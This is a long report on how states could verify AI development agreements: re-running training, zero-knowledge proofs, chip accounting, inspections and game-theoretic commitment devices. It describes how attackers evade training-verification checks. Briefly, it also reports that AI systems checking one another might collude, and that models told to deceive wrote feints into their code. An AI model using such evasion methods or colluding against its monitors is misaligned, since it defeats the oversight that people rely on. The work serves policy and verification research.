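Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced partial re-running in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. The trainer saved intermediate states and a list of the batches, and a verifier repeated selected updates and measured how far the resulting weights were from the trainer's. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a version for enforcing rules on large training runs, in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they held and developers would have to explain the snapshots with training transcripts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart build on Shavit's proposal to verify a treaty between states. They would use re-running to account for a data centre's chip-hours and show that too few remain for a forbidden run.

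Also in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published proof-of-training-data, which relies on memorisation. A model briefly fits examples unusually well after training on them, so a checkpoint carries traces of recent data. A verifier can look for those traces without repeating much of the training. But the declared data can leave all the expected traces even if the developer also trained on undeclared data. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the method does not reliably detect added data.

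Su and colleagues tested both approaches against an attacker that knew how the check worked and made the largest change that would pass it. On a four-billion-parameter language model, the attacker succeeded in 86 percent of attempts against a memorisation test. A distance test modelled on proof-of-learning stopped every attempt when the trainer kept a checkpoint after each step, but none when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The researchers, who were proposing a rival method, reconstructed only the checks and not the complete systems.

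### Training Witnesses

In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the developer's own machines do the re-running. Their "witness" is a certificate about a training run, unrelated to the servers that sign tree heads. At every update, a program running beside the training software records fingerprints of the batch, the optimiser's state, and the weights before and after, and adds them to a signed, append-only chain. It also re-runs 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random, using the same compiled code that the chips executed.

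Because hashing every weight at every step would be slow, the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed matrix and hashes the much smaller table that results. Changing only a few weights always alters the smaller table, so a change that leaves it unaltered must involve many weights, and the random re-runs are then more likely to detect it.

On a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two chips, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times the memory. It caught almost all data substitutions large enough, by published estimates, to poison a model. Detection rates closely matched the theory. When 1 percent of updates are re-run, 300 false updates give a 95 percent chance of detection, but ten give less than 10 percent. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing the fingerprint,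 and the system detected every attempt they plotted.

An honest run provably always passes, provided that re-running an update reproduces it. Because the proof assumes this, it does not establish how often real hardware would cause a false alarm. The verifier must also know the run's full starting state. Otherwise, an accurate certificate could cover only the last stretch of training and leave the model's earlier history unexplained.

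The greatest difficulty for rivals is that the developer owns the machine that runs the checking program. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify its workings. That assumption may be reasonable for their purpose, which is to let machine-learning researchers trust each other's published results, but it is weak for a company with state backing and a strategic reason to cheat. The alternative they mention, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, would be much slower.

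### OVIG

In OVIG, outsiders re-run parts of the training. Su and colleagues designed it for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the company did the work as ordered. The company posts Merkle roots of its checkpoints and finished model on a blockchain. A committee then re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training and votes, and the company loses a deposit if a segment fails.

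The committee computes two gradients on the same batch, one from its own re-run and one from the company's checkpoint. It looks at the whole distribution of differences between them, because a single measure of distance can hide a large change concentrated in a few places. To set the tolerance, Su and colleagues repeated honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, recorded the largest differences, and tripled them.

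They then tampered with 200 of every 1,000 segments in four ways: skipping part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected all the tampered segments and none of the honest ones. The attacker that knew the check also never succeeded, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart.

False alarms are rare per segment but add up over an audit. When Su and colleagues calibrated the tolerance on one training setup and used it on another, OVIG wrongly rejected 0.055 percent of honest segments on average and 1.1 percent at worst. If such errors are independent, an honest developer facing 300 checks has a 15 percent chance of at least one false alarm at the average rate and 96 percent at the worst rate. A treaty therefore could not treat a single failed check as a violation.

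The headline figure of 14.3 percent more computing than unverified training applies when a five-member committee re-runs 5 percent of a million-step job in segments of 2,000 steps. The committee then re-runs only 25 of the job's 500 segments. If five segments are false, which is 1 percent of the run, the committee has only about a 23 percent chance of re-running at least one of them. OVIG's perfect record applies only to the segments that someone re-runs, so the deposit has to deter cheating in the rest. With one-step segments, the same 5 percent would contain 50,000 separate checks, but total computing would rise to more than 16 times that of unverified training.

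Su and colleagues tested OVIG on fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model. They trained about 25 million of its weights in most tests and about a billion in one. They assume most of the committee is honest and exclude attacks on the optimiser's state. The committee also sees the data and checkpoints, which no frontier developer would show to a rival.

### Keeping the transcript secret

A verifier needs the developer's weights and data to re-run a segment, and those are what the developer most wants to protect. Three methods could let the check go ahead without handing them over:

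| | What the parties must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trusted data centre | Guards, inspections and at least one honest computer | Re-running the sample, plus a guarded site |
| Secure chip enclave | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering | Little extra computing, but years to develop a chip that rivals would accept |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking program | About 1,000 times the computing of each step proved, for small fine-tuning jobs |

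Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that all parties trust "a tall order", since each party would have to believe that the machines neither leak secrets nor report false results. Cankaya's design avoids the need for a computer that both sides trust by placing at least three small clusters in a sealed room inside the developer's own building, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Optical splitters send each cluster the same data. Each cluster re-runs the segment, and a result leaves the room only if all the results match. The parties need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters and one-way links.

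The clusters still need fast commercial chips, which might contain hidden flaws. In Cankaya's design, a simple, well-examined device therefore gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised chip cannot just repeat it. A device could still leak one bit each time it deliberately fails, so the parties would have to cap the number of failures. The whole room might need only three racks of servers, but nobody has built it.

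Parts of this have been done before. Nuclear researchers built a system called CIVET that analysed secret radiation measurements from warheads and showed inspectors only a pass or fail. More recently, Lawfare reports, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a check whose code all sides could inspect. It cites this as evidence that the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without revealing secrets. But code is easier to inspect than the chip that runs it. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

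An enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs approved code, keeps its data encrypted and signs a statement of what it ran. It is fast, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip and manages its keys. If one developer were American and the other Chinese, one of them would have to trust a chip from the other's country. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, adds that current enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and do not suit large-scale training of the most powerful models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install.

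In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations, commits to every intermediate value and answers random challenges. If any value is false, an answer will almost certainly fail. The verifier learns that the equations hold but learns nothing about the hidden values. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep-learning training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the examples, gradients and optimiser state, and reveals only hashes, budgets and whether the run followed the agreed policy.

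Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one fine-tuning step, in which only a small add-on to the model changes, took 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving is slow because chips built for fast, approximate arithmetic have to do exact arithmetic on large integers, and the proof must cover every intermediate value. For a seven-billion-parameter model, one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

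Sampling reduces these costs. Proving 300 steps out of a million, at 1,000 times the normal cost per step, adds 30 percent to the cost of the run. But full training is harder to prove than fine-tuning an add-on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times the normal cost, at which the same 300 proofs would cost 150 times as much as the run.

Today's proofs also fail to keep the training procedure private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model, but the public checking program encodes the procedure. For a frontier developer, that procedure may be a closely guarded secret.

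Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both problems. The developer commits to the procedure with a hash, which keeps it private. During training, the developer also commits to some of the intermediate results, and devices on the network cables independently record the traffic between servers, which makes it harder to invent a transcript for training that never happened. When the verifier challenges a step, ordinary chips re-run it, and the proof covers only randomly chosen numbers from each table of results. With 4,605 numbers checked per table, the chance of missing a falsification of 1 percent of the table is about 10⁻²⁰. This probability applies only to tables the verifier chooses to check, not to steps that go unchallenged.

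They estimate that their scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips. They expect a deployable prototype in about 36 months. The title of their paper overstates the evidence, because nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete training step, in the arithmetic chips actually use, for a language model of even a million parameters. They call producing one their riskiest milestone and accept that failure would force a redesign. Cankaya starts with the guarded room and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback, which seems the right order for any agreement needed within a few years.

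### From two billion parameters to the frontier

Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,384 chips. The largest model in Liu and Sharma's tests was 200 times smaller and used two chips. At Llama 3.1's scale, storage is a bigger obstacle than the computing for re-runs. If a run of ten million chip-hours has 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them takes 300,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on a trusted cluster of 1,024 similar chips. But each checkpoint contains 810 gigabytes of weights, so saving one per segment takes 8.1 petabytes, before counting the optimiser's state. Shorter segments would allow more checks for the same computing but would require even more storage.

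Frontier training also differs in kind from the tests. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, so the verifier has to reproduce that routing as well as the arithmetic. In reinforcement learning the model generates the material it learns from, so the verifier must also check that the recorded outputs came from the recorded model. Some runs span several data centres, with different organisations controlling the links. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list all three as open problems for their scheme.

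A commenter in the online discussion of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, recommends first verifying how models are used, and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. Such audits can miss targeted manipulation of training. For each of ten chosen predictions, Su and colleagues manipulated 100 steps of a 10,000-step run. All ten predictions changed, while the model's overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

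## Detecting work that was never recorded

Re-running declared training cannot reveal a second run in another building. A developer can show that a run took place with one good record, but to show that there were no others, it has to account for every chip that could have done the work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared compute, which is the chips and computing time a party has reported, and checks on undeclared compute, which is whatever it has left out. For declared compute, inspectors check that the models came from the training the party describes and that they have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. For undeclared compute, they check that the party can account for all the work in its known data centres and that it has no hidden ones.

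A party can hide a training run in the spare hours of chips that inspectors know about, or on chips they don't know about. Meters and network devices can expose unreported use of the known chips. To find unknown chips, inspectors need factory records, satellite images and people willing to talk.

### Six layers of verification

After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues arrived at six ways of overseeing AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months:

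| Layer | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of what it runs | Shows the most about how chips are used | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the traffic between chips for comparison with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
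| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably need a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Simple and ready to use | Depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well accomplices lie |
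| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | May not need the other side's consent | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. The hardware methods are further off, because many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these methods until research makes substantial progress. They describe a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of those answers are still research projects.

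They also consider the six layers largely independent, but the ones that rely on people may not be. Suppose whistleblowing, interviews and spying each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If their failures are unrelated, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. But a project that employs a few dozen loyal engineers in a guarded compound weakens all three at once, so the true figure could be much closer to 30 percent. A hardware check, such as monitoring electricity use, adds more because it doesn't depend on whether anyone on the team is willing to talk.

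Monitoring equipment in one data centre cannot detect work done in other buildings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists the absence of unreported training runs among the claims that network taps could establish, but only for the data centre that has the taps. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes similar equipment for an agreement between rival states. A commenter objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The author agreed that the problem was very important and said that the solutions were more political than technical.

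### Balancing the books for chips

Compute accounting starts from the chips. In the Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Few companies can make them. According to a 2025 brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

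The method resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. Take the developer from the earlier example, which owns 80,000 chips and declares 60,000:

1. Inspectors read the sales records of the chip makers, which show that the developer bought 85,000 chips.
2. The developer enters every resale and every scrapped chip in a registry, with evidence. It resold 2,000 chips and scrapped 3,000, so it should still have 80,000.
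3. Inspectors visit the declared data centres and check the chips against the registry. They find 60,000, which leaves 20,000 missing.
4. Inspectors then turn to how the developer used the chips they found. In a 30-day month, 60,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares 30 million for training and 9 million for serving customers, and the meters show 3 million of idle time and repairs. That leaves 1.2 million unexplained.

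The 20,000 missing chips are a more urgent problem than the unexplained hours in the declared data centres. The missing chips could supply the ten million chip-hours needed for a 405-billion-parameter model in 21 days, while the unexplained hours would take more than eight months to add up to the same amount.

The unexplained hours may also be a measuring error. Meters accurate only to within 5 percent could be off by 2.2 million chip-hours in a month, which is more than the gap. Random errors would average out over a year, but a similar gap every month could come from either steady theft or a meter that always reads slightly high, so inspectors need to calibrate the meters. They also need to know how much power a given job should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

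To find the 20,000 missing chips, inspectors can look for the electricity the chips use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. At that rate, 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 households.

Satellites can help locate a site of that size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists remote sensing among the methods a state can use without another state's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as independent verification, because public information about data centres is often incomplete. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group combines these images with building permits and company disclosures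 to estimate a site's power and computing capacity.

Outside observers still miss a great deal of computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered 500 systems but only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. A state could also try to hide 20,000 chips by dividing them among 20 ordinary buildings, each using 1.5 megawatts. Tracking chips from the factory onward avoids having to find every such building.

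Factory records help less with chips that have already changed hands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. If China declared 200,000 fewer chips than that estimate implies, inspectors could not tell whether it was hiding a cluster the size of Colossus or whether the estimate was too high.

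### Plan A's scheme

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how the United States and China might find nearly all the chips if they agreed to slow AI development. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments order the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to the factories. The governments trace existing chips by looking for giant data centres and following the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. They then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect.

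Plan A estimates that about 98.5 percent of existing chips would be found this way. 80,000 Hours' interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centres that a country could declare, and the cost of the first monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion. The equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $7 million to $70 million for a site with $7 billion of hardware, as Colossus had. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare. All these figures are the Plan A team's judgments, and no government has tested them.

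The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even 1.5 percent would be 3 million, roughly 15 times as many as Colossus has. Plan A argues that a covert project of this kind would still fall far behind the open ones, and calculates that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That margin depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how much the hidden project learns from everyone else's research.

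The smuggling figures give some reason to doubt the 98.5 percent, because smuggled chips have the worst paper trail and a government that meant to cheat would hide those first. Under a treaty, though, both governments would open their records, whereas the Chinese government had no reason to help enforce the American export controls that the smugglers evaded.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A makes computing visible but has no procedure for deciding which uses to forbid. When the two countries disagree in the scenario, their leaders bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. The critique argues that radar can show both sides in a nuclear standoff that missiles are in the air, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would probably go to a panel of experts who disagree about what it means. The critique also expresses doubt that China, which it estimates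 is about eight months behind, would accept such an invasive deal to avoid falling further behind. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and that whichever side is behind has more reason to want one.

The same critique warns that network taps would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. Alexander answers the broader charge of a surveillance state in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the plan to American rules for addictive medines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but go unnoticed by most people. The comparison fits chip registries, which contain serial numbers, better than taps, which carry what people type. Plan A's author conceded in the discussion that the plan would still work if far more of the computing that customers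 use kept no record of their conversations.

### What a count of chips misses

Limits on chips can stop a party from training dangerous models only as long as those models require many chips. If better algorithms cut the number needed tenfold, a party that has hidden 1 percent of the world's chips can do what used to take 10 percent. Harack and colleagues assume that such progress may be rapid.

When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers could publish and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. A third thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic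 progress depends on large amounts of computing power, which would leave little for a small hidden group to discover.

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, and one of its authors has said that most of the slowdown must come from regulation. But regulators would have to judge whether an ambiguous research paper concealed a dangerous advance. One sceptic in the discussion thought that governments could slow progress this way by at most a factor of two, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. The sceptic would rather destroy chip factories and their equipment, because physical objects are easier to control than ideas.

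A Plan A author replied that this might work as well or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions, but could be decisive if nobody else has any. The amount of undeclared compute a treaty can tolerate therefore depends on how much declared compute it allows. The sceptic answered that chips mostly fail after about five years and a covert project could not replace them.

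Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, is less advanced. According to Alexander, the largest successful distributed run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could commandeer in secret. Inspectors can probably ignore laptops for now, but they cannot ignore small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to split a run among many such centres with little loss of efficiency.

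Some research uses too few chips to show up in any registry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting dangerous research as well as large training runs, and the research restrictions would need separate verification. Power meters would not reveal a small team designing a more efficient training method. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering, the methods a small, loyal team defeats most easily.

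### Why a party may refuse inspection

A party may keep all its promises and still refuse to let inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals need enough transparency to confirm that the other side is complying, but the same transparency can show them what to steal or where to attack. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, they keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the great powers' arms competition before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, when Iraq had to convince its enemies that it had no banned weapons without making itself easier to attack.

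Inspectors would learn where a developer's chips are, as well as seeing weights and data it wants to keep secret, and a rival could use a complete list of chip locations to choose targets. American officials already worry about espionage. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a 2025 report that circulated in the White House and found all the new American AI data centres vulnerable. Poor security weakens the case for refusing inspection in one respect, because a rival that can already steal a secret gains less from an inspector seeing it. But it also makes inspection riskier, because an inspector could learn exactly where the weaknesses are.

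Gan's payoffs show how the tradeoff can block a deal. To deter cheating, inspection needs more than a 32 percent chance of timely detection. A developer will accept inspection only if the harm from exposing its secrets, minus any benefit from inspecting its rival, is less than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from joint restraint and a joint race. Suppose the two developers can choose among four levels of inspection, with these invented figures.

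| Inspection | Chance of detecting a hidden run | Harm from exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10% | 0.1 | Too weak |
| Chip counts at declared sites | 25% | 0.6 | Too weak |
| Short-notice searches of any building | 45% | 1.8 | Too revealing |
| Searches plus access to staff and code | 80% | 3.0 | Too revealing |

No row meets both conditions, so both developers race and each get 1.0. Suppose engineers invent a sealed device that makes the searches less revealing, with the same 45 percent chance of detection but a harm of only 0.5. Each developer then gets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 by accepting the deal. A heavier punishment could also make the deal work. If a detected cheater lost a further 1.0, the chance of detection would need to exceed only 0.7/3.2, or 22 percent, and counting chips at declared sites would be enough.

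Harack and colleagues call the tradeoff the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and they propose checks that reveal less. Each data centre would contain simple hardware built only for verification, and a jointly trusted data centre would analyse the evidence. They note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements politically possible, including the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where secrecy matters most and the devices move around.

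Sealed devices address the fear of theft better than the fear of attack, because they can conceal what a chip is computing but inspectors still need to know where the chip is. Chips could instead sign statements of their approximate location, although a party that extracted a chip's private key could fake them. Undeclared sites are harder still to check, because searching a military base may be the only way to be sure it contains no AI chips.

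Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could adopt the same presumption, but only for inspections that every party has accepted in advance, because a developer might refuse other inspections to protect its secrets rather than to hide chips.

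## Promises that depend on other promises or on evidence of danger

A developer that promises restraint unconditionally risks the worst payoff in Gan's table, 0.6, because its rival can still race. It could instead promise to hold back only if its rival does. This conditional commitment protects the developer and gives its rival a reason to hold back, since the rival can no longer race alone and collect 3.2. The commitment can work even in a single round if each developer can see the other's promise and neither can secretly change its own.

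### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) made this idea precise. Each player submits a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

Suppose each of the two developers in Gan's table can submit this matching program, one that always restrains, or one that always races. Each cell gives the payoff to the developer choosing the row, then its rival's.

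| | Rival: matching | Rival: always restrain | Rival: always race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| **Always restrain** | 0.6, 3.2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Always race** | 1.0, 1.0 | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the rival submits the matching program, a developer gets 2.5 by submitting it too. With any other program, the developer gets at most 1.0, because any difference in the text makes the rival race. Neither developer can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Racing was dominant in the original game because the rival's choice did not depend on the developer's own, but here it depends on which program the developer submits.

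The matching program never does worse than always racing, whatever the rival submits. Readable programs make joint restraint possible but don't guarantee it, because two programs that always race are also in equilibrium. A developer whose rival always races gets 1.0 whether it submits the matching program or always races too.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a much more general result in *A commitment folk theorem*. They define a commitment device as anything, such as a program, a contract or a hired agent, that picks a player's action based on the device the other player has chosen. One of their examples is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one, and if both spouses hire flexible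 lawyers, they settle amicably.

By the theorem, any two-player game with finitely many options has a set of devices whose equilibria yield every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its floor. A player's floor is the payoff it can secure even when the other player is trying to hurt it. In Gan's table the floor is 1.0, because a developer can always race and get at least that much. Players may also play the original game without committing.

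Unfair deals also meet the theorem's conditions. The developers could agree to a lottery with a 70 percent chance of joint restraint and a 30 percent chance that one named developer races alone. The favoured developer would expect 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 3.2 = 2.71 and the other 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.93. Both figures exceed 1.0, so this deal can be an equilibrium, and so can the same deal with the roles reversed. Kalai and colleagues point out that the players therefore need to settle on the same contract, and that ordinary talk can help. Talk helps more here than in the original dilemma because the developers are choosing which binding text to sign and don't have to trust each other's intentions.

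The developers can also run the lottery without a referee. Each picks a secret number between 0 and 1, and the digits after the decimal point in the sum decide the result. A developer that picks at random knows the other cannot bias the draw. If they exchange hash commitments before revealing their numbers, neither can choose its number after seeing the other's.

The theorem assumes that suitable devices exist, that they bind their owners, that each can respond to the other, and that each produces a definite action against every device it might meet. Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. The basic theorem also assumes that the players know the payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to players with private information, using devices that disclose a secret only if agreed conditions hold.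 A developer might accept a device that reveals its test result only in exchange for the rival's.

### From identical text to proof

Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two players who write the same rule, one in C++ and the other in Python. Their programs defect against each other because the texts differ. A list of acceptable texts would help only with programs that someone had thought of in advance.

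*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced matching with proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circle. It says that if a proof system can show that some statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

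1. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates.
2. If there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, FairBot 1 finds it and cooperates.
3. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The programs can be in different languages, and they need only a large, finite amount of searching.

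Whether two programs cooperate can depend on what each does when it finds no proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other cooperates, with a generous one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Two suspicious programs cooperate, as FairBots do. Two generous programs defect, because a proof of mutual defection makes itself true, just as a proof of mutual cooperation does for FairBots. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer scientists what two suspicious programs would do, around 95 percent wrongly predicted defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a suspicious program exploits a generous one.

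This favours holding back only after verifying that the rival will too, over holding back until the rival is caught cheating. But the result depends on each side being able to see the other's workings in full. If verification is poor, two developers following the first rule will race.

Instead of proving what its opponent will do, a program could run a copy of it, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and simulating its opponent the rest of the time. If that probability is 5 percent, a chain of simulations between two such programs lasts 20 runs on average. With three players, each run has a 95 percent chance of simulating two others, so it creates 1.9 new runs on average and the number of runs grows exponentially.

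### What outsiders can read in a company or state

A company's published rules do not determine its behavior the way code determines a program's. Its board can amend the rules, managers interpret them, and a new chief executive may ignore them. A government can repeal a law, or keep the law and secretly exempt a military laboratory from it.

Duclaux and colleagues, who count company bylaws and national constitutions as programs, show that if both players can change their conduct without the other noticing, the pure equilibria of the program game give exactly the outcomes of the original game. In Gan's table, that means both developers race. Publishing a rule therefore adds nothing if the developer can break it unseen, so the conditional promise depends on the records and searches described in earlier sections.

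Partial transparency can still help players cooperate. In experiments with programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency allowed more cooperation to last. They see this as both a benefit and a danger, because AI systems assigned to check one another might collude. They also note that tests deter cheating only if a player cannot tell a test from the real interaction.

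Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could imitate the proof-based programs with a "cooperative affidavit". Representatives of two institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. Each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, so signing the statement makes it true. Nothing enforces the affidavit, so it suits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma, where only a developer's own internal rules would stop it from racing.

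A developer can make parts of its conduct readable, even if not the whole organisation, by publishing rules that specify who decides, what they must measure and how they may amend the rules. If amendments take effect only 90 days after publication, rivals have time to respond, provided they would notice if the developer ignored the delay. Within one country, lawmakers can write laws with triggers, such as a limit on training that begins when a named agency certifies that other developers face the same limit. Two countries could pass matching laws, although each could still repeal its own.

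Code that releases funds comes closest to Tennenholtz's program. Developers can deposit money in a blockchain contract that pays it out when stated conditions hold, and everyone can read the code in advance. But the code has to rely on a signed report from inspectors for what happens in a data centre, and it may contain mistakes. In 2016 attackers used a flaw in the code of an investment fund called the DAO to drain about $50 million from it. The community running the Ethereum blockchain then changed the ledger to return the money, which showed that enough people acting together can overrule the code.

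AI systems could help with the reading. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Newer models would probably do better. The researchers also had models write programs to play against each other. Models told to deceive added feints to their code but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

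### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

Each developer may be unwilling to commit before the others. An assurance contract removes the risk of being bound alone, because it binds its signatories only once a stated number of parties have signed. Kalai and colleagues describe the simplest case, a property sale in which the contract takes effect only if the buyer and seller sign the same document.

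In an invented example with three developers, A, B and C, each developer that holds back gives up 3 but makes all three safer, which is worth 2 to each of them.

| Other developers holding back | Payoff from racing | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| One | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 4 | 3 |

Racing always pays 1 more, so without a contract all three race and get 0. If all three held back, each would get 3.

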